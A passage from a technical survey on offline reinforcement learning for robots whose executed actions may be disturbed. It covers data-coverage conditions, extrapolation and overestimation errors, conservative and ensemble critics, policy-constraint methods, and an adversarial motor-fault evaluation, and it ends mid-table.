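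The perturbation set determines how many executed actions matter. In the PR-MDP of Tessler and colleagues, the whole action range matters in every state the robot can reach, while in the NR-MDP only a narrower band does. With torques between −1 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, an intended torque of 0.5 can become anything from 0.35 to 0.55. A deterministic expert executes only one action in each state, so its log contains almost none of the actions even in this narrow band.

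### What happens after the first disturbance

One might hope that rare disturbances leave most of an episode within the data. Consider a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.01$ and an episode of 1,000 steps. The chance of at least one replaced action is

$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996,$$

or more than 99.99%, and the expected number is 10. Even over 100 steps, the chance is 63%.

A replaced action can affect many later steps. Suppose an adversary jerks the knee of a robot whose log contains only smooth walking. The robot may land in a posture that never occurs in the log. Even if nothing disturbs the next step, the log has no action for that posture, so the policy must extrapolate, and the action it chooses may lead to another unfamiliar posture. If the robot needs 20 steps to return to its normal gait, about 18% of all steps fall within 20 steps after a replaced action. If it never returns, the rest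 of the episode is outside the data.

The number of possible outcomes can also multiply with each step. Jiang and Xie describe an extreme case in which every sequence of actions leads to its own state, like the branches of a tree, and no dataset can cover all policies well. In such a tree, if each step has three possible disturbances, even a single deterministic policy could end in $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ different states after ten steps. Real robots reach fewer distinct states because many disturbed paths lead back to the same gait, but only if the policy responds sensibly.

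In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study policies learned only from an expert's demonstrations, in systems where the effects of a disturbance die out by themselves. They prove that in some of these systems, a smooth deterministic policy's errors during execution exceed its errors on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, because it depends on the type of policy, not the algorithm.

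Their proof also uses two worlds. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't show which system produced them. A policy that imitates the expert closely therefore destabilises one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, an imitation policy's own responses made it drift further and further away, while random actions caused errors that were larger at first but did not grow.

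This theorem concerns a policy's own errors, not outside disturbances, but a disturbance also takes a robot to the kind of states missing from the data, where its learned responses are least reliable. Simchowitz and colleagues find that, in stable systems, the problem can be avoided with sufficiently spread-out expert data or with more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time. In unstable systems, such as a robot that falls over without active control, changing the type of policy is no longer enough in the worst case, but spread-out data still help.

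### Coverage in games with an opponent

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) asked how much of a game an offline dataset must cover. In their games, the agent and the opponent act at the same time, and the reward and next state depend on both actions. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, $\mu^*$ also maximizes the agent's worst-case return.

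They compare three conditions on the data, from weakest to strongest:

- *Single strategy concentration*: the data cover the equilibrium pair $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$.
- *Unilateral concentration*: the data cover $(\mu^*,\nu)$ for every opponent strategy $\nu$, and $(\mu,\nu^*)$ for every agent strategy $\mu$.
- *Uniform concentration*: the data cover every pair of actions in every state.

Covering the optimal policy is enough for a single agent, but Cui and Du prove that covering the equilibrium pair is not enough in a zero-sum game. They also prove that learning can fail when the data lack just one of the deviations that unilateral concentration requires. Their proof uses two one-step games that differ in a single reward. In each game, the agent chooses a row to maximise the reward and the opponent chooses a column to minimise it.

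| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in game 1 and $(a_2,b_2)$ in game 2. The dataset contains every pair except $(a_2,b_1)$, so it covers each game's equilibrium but can't be used to tell the games apart.

Cui and Du measure failure by the duality gap. This is what the agent could earn with a best reply to the learned opponent, minus what the learned agent earns against its worst opponent. Suppose an algorithm learns to play $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ with probability $q$:

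1. In game 1, the agent could earn $0.5 - 0.25q$ by playing $a_1$, and the opponent could hold it to $0.25p$ by playing $b_1$. The gap is at least $0.5 - 0.25(p+q)$.
2. In game 2, the agent could earn $0.75 + 0.25q$ by playing $a_2$, and the opponent could hold it to $0.75 - 0.25p$ by playing $b_2$. The gap is at least $0.25(p+q)$.

These two lower bounds add up to 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, however much data the algorithm has. Cui and Du give a pessimistic algorithm whose gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples when unilateral concentration holds.

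Later theory has kept the unilateral coverage condition. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) also treats single-policy coverage as provably insufficient for games. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) still assumes unilateral coverage and describes it as the weakest sufficient condition in the worst case.

### What carries over to disturbed actions

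An action-robust problem is also a zero-sum game, but Cui and Du's theorem does not apply to it as stated. Their proof changes the reward of one action pair and keeps the others fixed. With disturbed actions, the reward depends only on the executed action, so all pairs that produce the same executed action share a reward. The five-action illustration has nine pairs of intended action and disturbance but only five executed actions, and a record of action 2 is evidence about three of those pairs.

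This reduces the amount of data needed but does not remove the impossibility. The illustration is a two-world proof that respects the shared rewards, because action 4 can be reached only by intending 3 and adding 1. It shows that having the best intended action in the log is not enough.

The PR-MDP needs an example with several steps, because in a one-step task the adversary's replacement action yields the same reward whatever the agent intends, so its absence from the data can't affect which intended action is best. In the previous section's gait example, the steady gait was worth 9 and the fast gait 7.1. If a jerk during the fast gait lost only one step's reward instead of causing a fall, the fast gait would be worth 13.5. We can't tell which gait is better from a log that has both gaits but no jerk during the fast one.

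A robot designer also needs only part of Cui and Du's condition, because the duality gap adds both players' losses and the designer cares only about the agent's. In each of the two games above, an agent that plays each row half the time loses 0.125 relative to the best worst case, and no strategy guarantees a smaller loss across both. Cui and Du's argument for the agent's half of the guarantee uses only the coverage of $\mu^*$ against all opponents, so the data need not cover other agent strategies against the equilibrium opponent.

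Putting these points together gives a condition for disturbed actions. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the best worst case, and let $d^{\pi^*,\nu}(s,\tilde a)$ be the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$ *executing* $\tilde a$ under perturbation $\nu$. The data should satisfy

$$\sup_{\nu\in\mathcal U}\;\max_{s,\tilde a}\;\frac{d^{\pi^*,\nu}(s,\tilde a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,\tilde a)} < \infty.$$

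The dataset must cover every action an adversary can make the robust policy execute, in every state the adversary can drive it to.

The bandit argument explains why this kind of coverage is useful. Let $W(\pi)$ be the worst-case return of a policy and $W^-(\pi)$ a lower bound on it computed from the data. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest bound, then

$$W(\pi^*) - W(\hat\pi) \;\le\; W(\pi^*) - W^-(\pi^*).$$

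The right-hand side is small if the data accurately determine the robust policy's worst case. In the illustration, they do so in the world where action 4 is worth −5. The robust choice there is 2, the log contains all of its possible executions, and a pessimistic learner finds it. In the other world, the robust choice is 3, but the log does not contain all of its possible executions, so the same learner chooses 2. The learner also does at least as well as any other policy whose disturbed executions are all well recorded, so poor coverage of the robust policy need not be disastrous if the data cover some acceptable policy well.

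Unilateral coverage is a stricter condition than many problems require. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, point out that it is unavoidable only in the worst case. In one of their examples, the agent earns 0.5 at the equilibrium pair of actions, 0.75 if only the opponent switches to either of its other two actions, and 0.25 if only the agent switches to either of its own. A few records are enough to rule out these deviations, so only the equilibrium pair needs an accurate estimate. Suppose that pair makes up 90% of the data, each of the four deviations makes up 0.1%, and the target accuracy is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the older bound requires ten million samples and theirs about 11,000. For a robot, this suggests that the log only has to contain rough evidence about disturbances that are clearly harmless.

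Such conditions are also hard to check in practice. Chen and Zhang (2026) observe in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* that unilateral coverage is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data suffice to find it. The condition for disturbed actions has the same flaw. For a known candidate policy, a designer can check whether the log contains the possible disturbed actions at each recorded state. But this check covers only one step, because the states that follow a missing action are also unknown.

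Chen and Zhang avoid the circularity by measuring coverage around a known reference policy and penalising each player for departing from its reference. They analyse one-round games, and their error bound includes a factor of $e^{\eta m}$, where $m$ is the number of players and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For two players, the factor is about 7 at $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\eta = 5$. The penalty also restrains the adversary, so the solution does not protect against the full worst case.

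### Robust partial coverage and double pessimism

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, develop a comparable theory for robust MDPs. The data come from an environment with nominal transition probabilities $P^\star$, while the deployed policy may face any transitions in a set $\Phi(P^\star)$ around them. Their condition, *robust partial coverage*, is that

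$$C^\star = \sup_{h}\;\sup_{P\in\Phi(P^\star)}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{b}_{h}}\!\left[\left(\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{P,h}(s,a)}{d^{b}_{h}(s,a)}\right)^{2}\right] < \infty,$$

where $d^b_h$ is the distribution of the data at step $h$, and $d^{\pi^*}_{P,h}$ is the distribution that the optimal robust policy would produce at that step under transitions $P$. If a pair makes up 0.1% of the data but 10% of the robust policy's experience under some perturbation, it contributes $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$ to the coefficient. Earlier robust methods often required the data to cover every policy, whereas this condition concerns only the best robust one.

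Their algorithm is called doubly pessimistic because it guards against two kinds of uncertainty, the limits of the data and the changes at deployment:

1. It fits a transition model to the data and keeps every model whose predictions are close to the fitted one on the recorded state-action pairs. The result is a confidence region $\widehat{\mathcal P}$.
2. It scores each policy by its lowest value over all models $P$ in the region and all perturbed transitions $\tilde P$ around each model, and returns the policy with the highest score:

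$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \inf_{P\in\widehat{\mathcal P}}\;\inf_{\tilde P\in\Phi(P)} V^\pi_{\tilde P}.$$

In the five-action illustration, both worlds would stay in the confidence region because they agree on every recorded action. Under the worst disturbance in the worse world, the scores are 0.5, 0.6 and −5, so the algorithm selects 2 as the intended action.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the optimal robust policy is at most

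$$\sqrt{C^\star}\,\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_h(n)},$$

where $H$ is the episode length and $\mathrm{Err}_h(n)$ bounds the mean squared error of the predicted worst-case value one step ahead. In their examples, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories.

For disturbed actions, the difficulty lies in that error term. Robust partial coverage is not enough, even though Tessler and colleagues showed that a PR-MDP is a robust MDP, because the coefficient $C^\star$ counts *intended* actions when disturbances are written as changed transitions. In the illustration, intended action 3 is in the log, so $C^\star$ is finite in both worlds, but the worst case of that action is still unknown.

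The theorem still holds because it also requires $\mathrm{Err}_h(n)$ to be small. In the perturbation sets that Blanchet and colleagues work out in detail, the possible transitions for a state-action pair are variations on that pair's nominal transitions, so records of the pair are enough to estimate its worst case. With disturbed actions, the possible transitions for intended action 3 include those of action 4. If we treat the illustration's rewards as the values of the next states, the worst case of action 3 ranges from −5 to 0.7 across models in the confidence region. More records of action 3 will not narrow that range. The error shrinks only if the log contains the disturbed actions, or if an additional assumption links their effects to those of recorded actions.

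The doubly pessimistic objective is also hard to compute for a walking robot, because each candidate policy requires minimizing over all plausible models and perturbations. Most practical offline methods instead use a learned critic, which assigns a value to every action, whether or not the dataset contains it.

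## What do out-of-distribution transitions do to value estimates?

When the dataset contains nothing similar to an action, the critic's value for that action can be badly wrong. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this mistake *extrapolation error* and attributed it to missing data and two other causes. A few recorded next states may misrepresent the true transition probabilities, and training weights each state-action pair by how often it appears in the dataset, not by how often the new policy uses it.

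The Bellman update carries these errors to recorded actions. In the first section's example, the target was $2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 11$, where 10 was the critic's estimate of the next action's value. If that action is really worth 6, the correct target is 7.4, so the target for the recorded torque is 3.6 too high. This makes the target for the previous step about 3.2 too high, and so on back along the trajectory.

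*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies the critic's tendency to extrapolate linearly beyond the data as a key factor in extrapolation error. Suppose the log contains torques from 0.2 to 0.6 in some state, and their values rise linearly from 6 to 8. A critic that extends this line predicts a value of 10 at a torque of 1.0 and 0 at −1.0, even if a torque of 1.0 makes the robot fall and −1.0 is harmless.

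### How maximising selects overestimates

Extrapolation errors can cause overestimation even if they average zero, because the policy is trained to choose the action with the highest estimate, and an estimate can be highest because its error is large and positive. Suppose ten actions are all worth 10 and the critic's errors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 11.5. *MinMaxMin Q-learning* (2024) describes this consistent overestimate and how the Bellman equation spreads it.

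Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the spread with a recursion. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the size of the critic's total error after $k$ rounds, and $\delta_k(s,a)$ the new error from fitting that round's targets. Then

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big].$$

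Training keeps $\delta_k$ small only at recorded pairs. The maximum on the right-hand side covers all actions, so a large error at an unrecorded action can affect the value estimate of a recorded one. Kumar and colleagues showed large errors spreading from rarely recorded regions into well-recorded ones in a small grid world.

An offline learner never tries the overrated action, so it keeps training its policy towards that action and using the inflated value in further targets.

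### What the experiments found

Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG offline on Hopper in three ways:

- The *final buffer* test used a million steps from another DDPG agent's training, with strong exploration noise for variety.
- In the *concurrent* test, a second agent learned from exactly the same data as the agent that was collecting them.
- The *imitation* test used a million steps from a trained expert.

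The offline agent did much worse than the data-collecting agent in every test, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent test is the most informative because the two agents shared an algorithm and a dataset. The main difference was that only the data-collecting agent controlled the robot, so only its mistakes produced corrective data.

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard online algorithm, on expert HalfCheetah data. Its returns were negative although its predicted values were enormous, and adding more expert data did not help. Data from a random policy caused much less trouble because they contain every kind of action. Scores in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) show the same pattern on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored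 30.5 with random data and −1.9 with expert data, while simple imitation scored 2.1 and 107.0, respectively.

More recently, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) separated the effect of missing data from that of repeated updates by using datasets with uniform coverage, so that missing actions could not explain the errors. It compared two versions of DQN, a Q-learning algorithm for discrete actions. One used a single recorded reward before relying on the critic's estimate, and the other used several. The single-step version still accumulated large errors relative to the true values, so filling in the missing actions would not remove all the error from a long task.

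*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) shows that the error in a value estimate is exactly the sum of the residuals at all later steps, where a residual is the gap between an estimate and its one-step target. A discount factor limits this accumulation to roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Targets that span several recorded steps contain fewer residuals, but they assume that the robot repeats the logged actions.

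That assumption fits action robustness poorly. A ten-step target from an undisturbed log contains ten undisturbed steps, but in a PR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$, there is about a 65% chance that the adversary would have replaced at least one of those actions.

### Adding an adversary

An adversary also selects errors, but in the opposite direction. It picks the action with the lowest estimate, which can be lowest because its error is large and negative. The two selections may not cancel out.

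A stylised calculation shows why they generally don't. Let every state have ten actions of equal true value, and let each backup (each application of the Bellman update) add an independent, normally distributed error to each estimate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of ten such errors averages $m \approx 1.54$, and the lowest averages −1.54. In the PR-MDP, the value of a state gives weight $1-\alpha$ to the highest estimate and $\alpha$ to the lowest, so after many backups its bias $B$ satisfies

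$$B = \gamma B + (1-\alpha)m - \alpha m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{(1-2\alpha)\,m}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the players contribute as follows:

| Who selects by estimated value | Bias in the state value |
|---|---|
| The adversary alone | about −15 |
| The agent alone, with its weight of 0.9 | about +138 |
| Both | about +123 |

If the true reward is 1 per step, the correct value is 100, but the critic's estimate is about 223. The adversary reduces the overestimate only slightly because it has a tenth of the weight. If neither player selected actions by estimated value, the same errors would have a mean of zero and accumulate to a standard deviation of only about 7. Selection causes most of the error in the estimate because it gives the individual errors a consistent sign.

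The biases would cancel at $\alpha = 0.5$, but a designer chooses $\alpha$ to match the expected faults, not to correct the critic's errors. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) does use an adversary as a correction, but this adversary is a "dummy player" that only adjusts the reward, so the designer can choose the adjustments to offset the bias from the maximum. Even then, zero average bias would not be enough to identify the best action.

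In the NR-MDP, the bias depends on how many choices the agent and the adversary each have. Suppose each of ten intended actions can become any of three executed actions, none of them shared. The agent then picks the highest of ten minima, which averages 0.26, and the accumulated bias is about +26. If the agent's policy is fixed, only the minimum of three remains, and the bias is about −85. A smooth critic makes similar errors for neighbouring actions, which weakens the adversary's selection. This moves the bias up towards +154 when the agent picks the action and towards 0 when its policy is fixed.

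These numbers show that we can't assume a robust critic is pessimistic just because its target contains a minimum. They don't predict the bias for a real robot, because real errors are correlated, vary in size and persist from one update to the next.

### Imaginary weaknesses and missed dangers

Averaging the bias obscures two different failures. In one, the critic underestimates the value of a harmless disturbance, such as the jolt in the second section, which it rated at 2 although the true value was 8. Because there is no simulator to correct the estimate, the adversary can choose that jolt in every update, and the agent gives up performance to guard against a weakness it doesn't have.

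The other involves the damaging jolt, which the critic rated at 8 although its true value was 2. The adversary therefore ignores it. Offline training has no exploration noise that would reveal the danger, so the agent keeps relying on a state from which one disturbance can make it fall.

Together, the two failures can reverse a decision. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the best action in each of two states is worth 10. In the first state, the worst jolt is the harmless one, so the true value is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 = 9.8$, but the critic estimates 9.2. In the second state, the worst jolt is the damaging one, so the true value is 9.2, but the critic estimates 9.8, and the agent will prefer this more dangerous state.

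Linear extrapolation can make the agent and the adversary choose opposite ends of the same line. In the earlier example, the agent would choose a torque of 1.0, which makes the robot fall, and the adversary would choose the harmless −1.0.

### Conservative Q-Learning

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with overestimates by adding a penalty to the critic's training. In each round the critic solves

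$$\min_Q\;\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\mu(\cdot\mid s)}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual Bellman target and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term lowers the values of actions drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$, usually one close to the current policy. The second raises the values of recorded actions, and the last fits the targets.

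If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \lambda\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $y(s,a)$ the average target. Suppose 90% of the records in a state contain action A and 10% contain action B, while $\mu$ chooses each half the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the update raises A by 0.44 and lowers B by 4. Averaged over the policy's choices, the value falls by about 1.8.

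Kumar and colleagues prove that, when $\mu$ equals the policy and $\lambda$ is large enough, the critic's average value for that policy is at most its true value. They also tested this on Hopper by subtracting the learned policy's true value from its predicted value. The "simpler penalty" below omits the term that raises the values of recorded actions. BEAR, a 2019 method by Kumar and colleagues, keeps the policy near recorded actions.

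| Data | CQL | CQL, simpler penalty | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,500 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 |

Only the two CQL versions underestimated the true values on all three datasets. Similarly, in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025), CQL's predicted starting values came closest to the logged average of −1.36, while an older method, neural fitted Q-iteration, overestimated badly. But the logged average measures the behaviour policy's performance, so a policy that improved on it should have a higher value.

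CQL's guarantee covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action, which is an important limitation when an adversary can change the executed action. In the formula above, CQL raises the value of a recorded action by $\lambda$ if $\mu$ never chooses it. If the log includes a torque that makes the robot stumble and the policy never intends it, CQL overestimates that torque's value, so the learner misses the danger. A designer could include the adversary's actions in $\mu$, but the guarantee would then apply only to the learned adversary, not to the strongest possible one.

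The simpler penalty guarantees a lower bound on the value of each action. If every estimate is at or below the true value, the adversary's minimum over those estimates is at or below the true minimum, so the resulting worst-case value is safe to rely on, though it may be far too low. But the theory for both versions of the penalty assumes that the data give every action some probability in each recorded state, and a log of an expert walking falls far short of that.

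For an unrecorded action, $\beta$ is zero and the penalty in the formula is infinite. In a neural network, the value stays finite because the outputs for different actions share weights. *RankQ* (2026) still describes CQL's pessimism as unbounded, and warns that long training can cause large drops in value and very steep gradients with respect to the action. An adversary trained to descend the critic's gradient, as in Action-Robust DDPG, would follow slopes that the penalty created.

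### Pessimism from disagreement

Ensemble methods train several critics from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The critics tend to agree at recorded pairs, because training fits them all to the same targets, and to disagree elsewhere. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, proposed SAC-N, which uses the lowest of $N$ estimates in the target. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, the target is

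$$y = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\Big[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_j(s',a')\Big].$$

If the estimates for an action are normally distributed with mean $\bar Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected minimum is approximately

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and $\pi$ here is the number 3.14. The amount subtracted is about 0.6 standard deviations for 2 critics, 1.6 for 10 and 3.0 for 500. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related approach that subtracts a chosen multiple directly, using $\bar Q - b\,\sigma$.

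On HalfCheetah data, An and colleagues confirmed that taking the minimum across critics lowers value estimates much more for random actions than for recorded ones. SAC-N also outperformed CQL on many tasks, whereas the ensembles in the table above produced enormous overestimates. The number of critics partly explains the difference, since those ensembles had at most 20 and SAC-N needed 500 to learn stably on Hopper's medium data.

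An and colleagues traced this need to critics that slope in the same direction. Near a recorded action $a$, moving a distance $k$ in direction $w$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\,w^{\mathsf T}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big)\,w.$$

If all the critics have the same slope with respect to knee torque, their estimates for unrecorded knee torques will agree even when they are all wrong, and the penalty for disagreement disappears in that direction. An improved method, EDAC, trains the critics to have different slopes and can need only a tenth as many.

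In action-robust learning, an ensemble of critics can miss a harmful perturbation if they all extrapolate in the same way, and their disagreement can make a perturbation look more harmful than it is. Suppose the critics' value estimates for one perturbation have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while those for a second have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. With ten critics, the expected minima are about 2.7 and 1.8, so the adversary chooses the second perturbation, which is probably the less harmful one. The spread of the estimates showed that the second perturbation's value was much less certain, but taking the minimum discarded that information.

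### The adversary at the edge of the data

Pessimism is usually meant to keep the agent away from unfamiliar actions, so the critic only has to rate them below good recorded ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL with a strong enough penalty is "gap-expanding", meaning that it exaggerates the difference in value between the logged actions and those drawn from $\mu$. This protects the agent, but the penalty also obscures which low-valued actions are really harmful, and an adversary has to identify those.

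Consider an NR-MDP with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a log that contains torques between 0.4 and 0.8 in some state, all with a value of 10. Suppose the critic subtracts 1 from this value for every 0.1 that a torque falls outside the range. If the agent intends 0.8, the executed torque can lie between 0.62 and 0.82, and the adversary picks 0.82, just outside the data. If the agent intends 0.4, the adversary picks 0.26. The agent can avoid the penalty by intending a torque between about 0.56 and 0.77, because every possible executed torque is then within the logged range.

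That policy is sensibly cautious when the log contains such a range. But if a deterministic expert always used 0.6 in this state, every intended torque has possible outcomes that the log does not record. The agent then does best by intending about 0.67, which centres the possible torques on 0.6. It learns to imitate the expert with a small compensation for the adversary, regardless of which side of 0.6 is dangerous or whether either is.

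In the PR-MDP, the adversary can go as far from the data as it likes, and the result can be worse than excessive caution. In the second section's gait example, the true worst-case values were 7.1 for the fast gait and 9 for the steady one, because a jerk made the robot fall only during the fast gait. Suppose the log contains both gaits but no jerks, and a pessimistic critic gives a jerk the same low value $K$ in each. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated values are

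$$V_{\text{fast}} = \frac{0.9 \times 1.5 + 0.1K}{1-0.81} \approx 7.1 + 0.53K, \qquad V_{\text{steady}} = \frac{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1K}{1-0.81} \approx 4.7 + 0.53K.$$

The fast gait's estimated value is about 2.4 higher than the steady gait's for every $K$. Making the critic more pessimistic lowers both estimates equally, so the agent never switches to the steady gait. With $K = 0$, the estimate of 7.1 is a valid guarantee for the fast gait, but the agent misses the steady gait, which guarantees 9.

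The critic can't learn the difference from the states that follow a jerk, either. As Kumar and colleagues point out, offline training evaluates the critic only at recorded states, though possibly with unrecorded actions. If a jerk is missing from the data, the critic therefore extrapolates its value directly, and no update starts from the posture in which the jerk leaves the robot. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Jiang and Tan, makes the related criticism that methods that suppress unfamiliar actions give an agent little help once it is in an unfamiliar state.

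Some recent methods try to sort unrecorded actions instead of penalising them all. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses the reconstruction error of a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to help separate beneficial actions from detrimental ones. On 10,000 recorded states, the critic gave higher values to the actions labelled beneficial, but these were the critic's own estimates, so the result doesn't establish that the actions would do well. An adversary would need the same sorting to identify harmful actions correctly, including jolts whose consequences nobody recorded.

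## Does keeping a policy close to its data protect it from action errors?

A pessimistic critic lowers the values of unfamiliar actions. Many offline methods instead keep the policy close to the actions in the log, so that errors in the values of other actions matter less. This works well as long as the robot executes the actions the policy selects. But these methods restrict only the intended action, and a weak motor can turn a familiar intended action into an unfamiliar executed one.

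### How BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL stay near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to address extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model on the log to produce actions that resemble those recorded in a given state. To act, it draws candidates from this model, adjusts each one slightly with a second network, and executes the candidate with the highest Q-value. It chooses the next action in the critic's targets in the same way. With typical settings, it draws 100 candidates and adjusts each by at most 0.05. If the recorded torque in some state is always 0.6, BCQ's torque there will be between about 0.55 and 0.65.

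Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made the online algorithm TD3 work offline with a single change to its policy update. Their method, TD3+BC, adds a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises the policy for departing from the recorded action. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s)-a\|^2\Big],$$

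where $\lambda$ is usually 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values in the batch. This penalty is soft. If the log always contains a torque of 0.6 and the critic's slope at the chosen torque is $q$, the best torque is $0.6 + \lambda q/2$. Suppose one extra unit of torque would raise the value by 20% of the average Q-value. The policy then moves by 0.25, to 0.85.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates its critic at an unrecorded action. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions by minimising

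$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big],$$

where the weight $w$ is typically 0.7 if $Q(s,a)$ is above $V(s)$ and 0.3 if it is below. If a state has two equally common actions worth 8 and 10, this gives $V = 9.4$, which is closer to the better action than the average of 9. The critic's target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, so it needs no next action. The policy then imitates the log, giving each recorded action a weight of $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. With the common setting $\beta = 3$, the two actions receive weights of about 6 and 0.015.

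Policies trained in these ways tend to reproduce the behaviour in their data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline algorithms failed to outperform the behaviour policy when the data came from a single policy. None of the three objectives includes the executed action. If a policy learns to output an action of 0.6 and the motor delivers 70% of it, the robot executes 0.42, and nothing in training has discouraged a gait in which 0.42 makes the robot fall.

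### Attacking the finished policies

In a 2024 study (revised in 2025), Ayabe and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated robots with faulty motors: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which have three, six and eight motors. Each motor executes $(1+\delta)$ times its command, where the vector $\delta$ has one entry per motor and stays fixed for a whole episode, like a worn joint. The entries range from −0.3 to 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from −0.5 to 0.5 for Ant.

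The random test draws each entry uniformly from this range. The adversarial test searches for a harmful $\delta$ by differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate vectors over 30 generations:

1. For each candidate, add a multiple of the difference between two other candidates to the best vector so far. The multiple is a random number between 0.5 and 1.
2. Take each entry of the trial vector from this combination with a probability of about 70%, and otherwise from the old candidate. At least one entry always comes from the combination.
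3. Clip the entries to the allowed range, run the policy under the trial vector, and keep the trial if its average return is no higher than the old candidate's.

For example, suppose the best vector has a knee entry of −0.2, which weakens the knee by 20%, two other candidates have knee entries of −0.1 and 0.1, and the multiple is 0.8. The new entry is $-0.2 + 0.8 \times (-0.1 - 0.1) = -0.36$, which clipping changes to −0.3. The populations contain 45 vectors for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant.

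The search doesn't need access to the policy's network, but it needs a simulator, so it can't be part of purely offline training. It may also miss the most harmful vector, so the true worst-case score could be lower than the scores below.

Ayabe and colleagues compared three offline algorithms (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL), trained on D4RL expert data, with three online algorithms (TD3, SAC and PPO). They then repeated the offline training on medium-expert and medium data. The table shows the average scores for the three algorithms in each group, and its last column gives the attacked score divided by the undisturbed score.

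| Robot and training | Undisturbed | Random | Attacked | Retained under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 | 15% |
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 | 20% |
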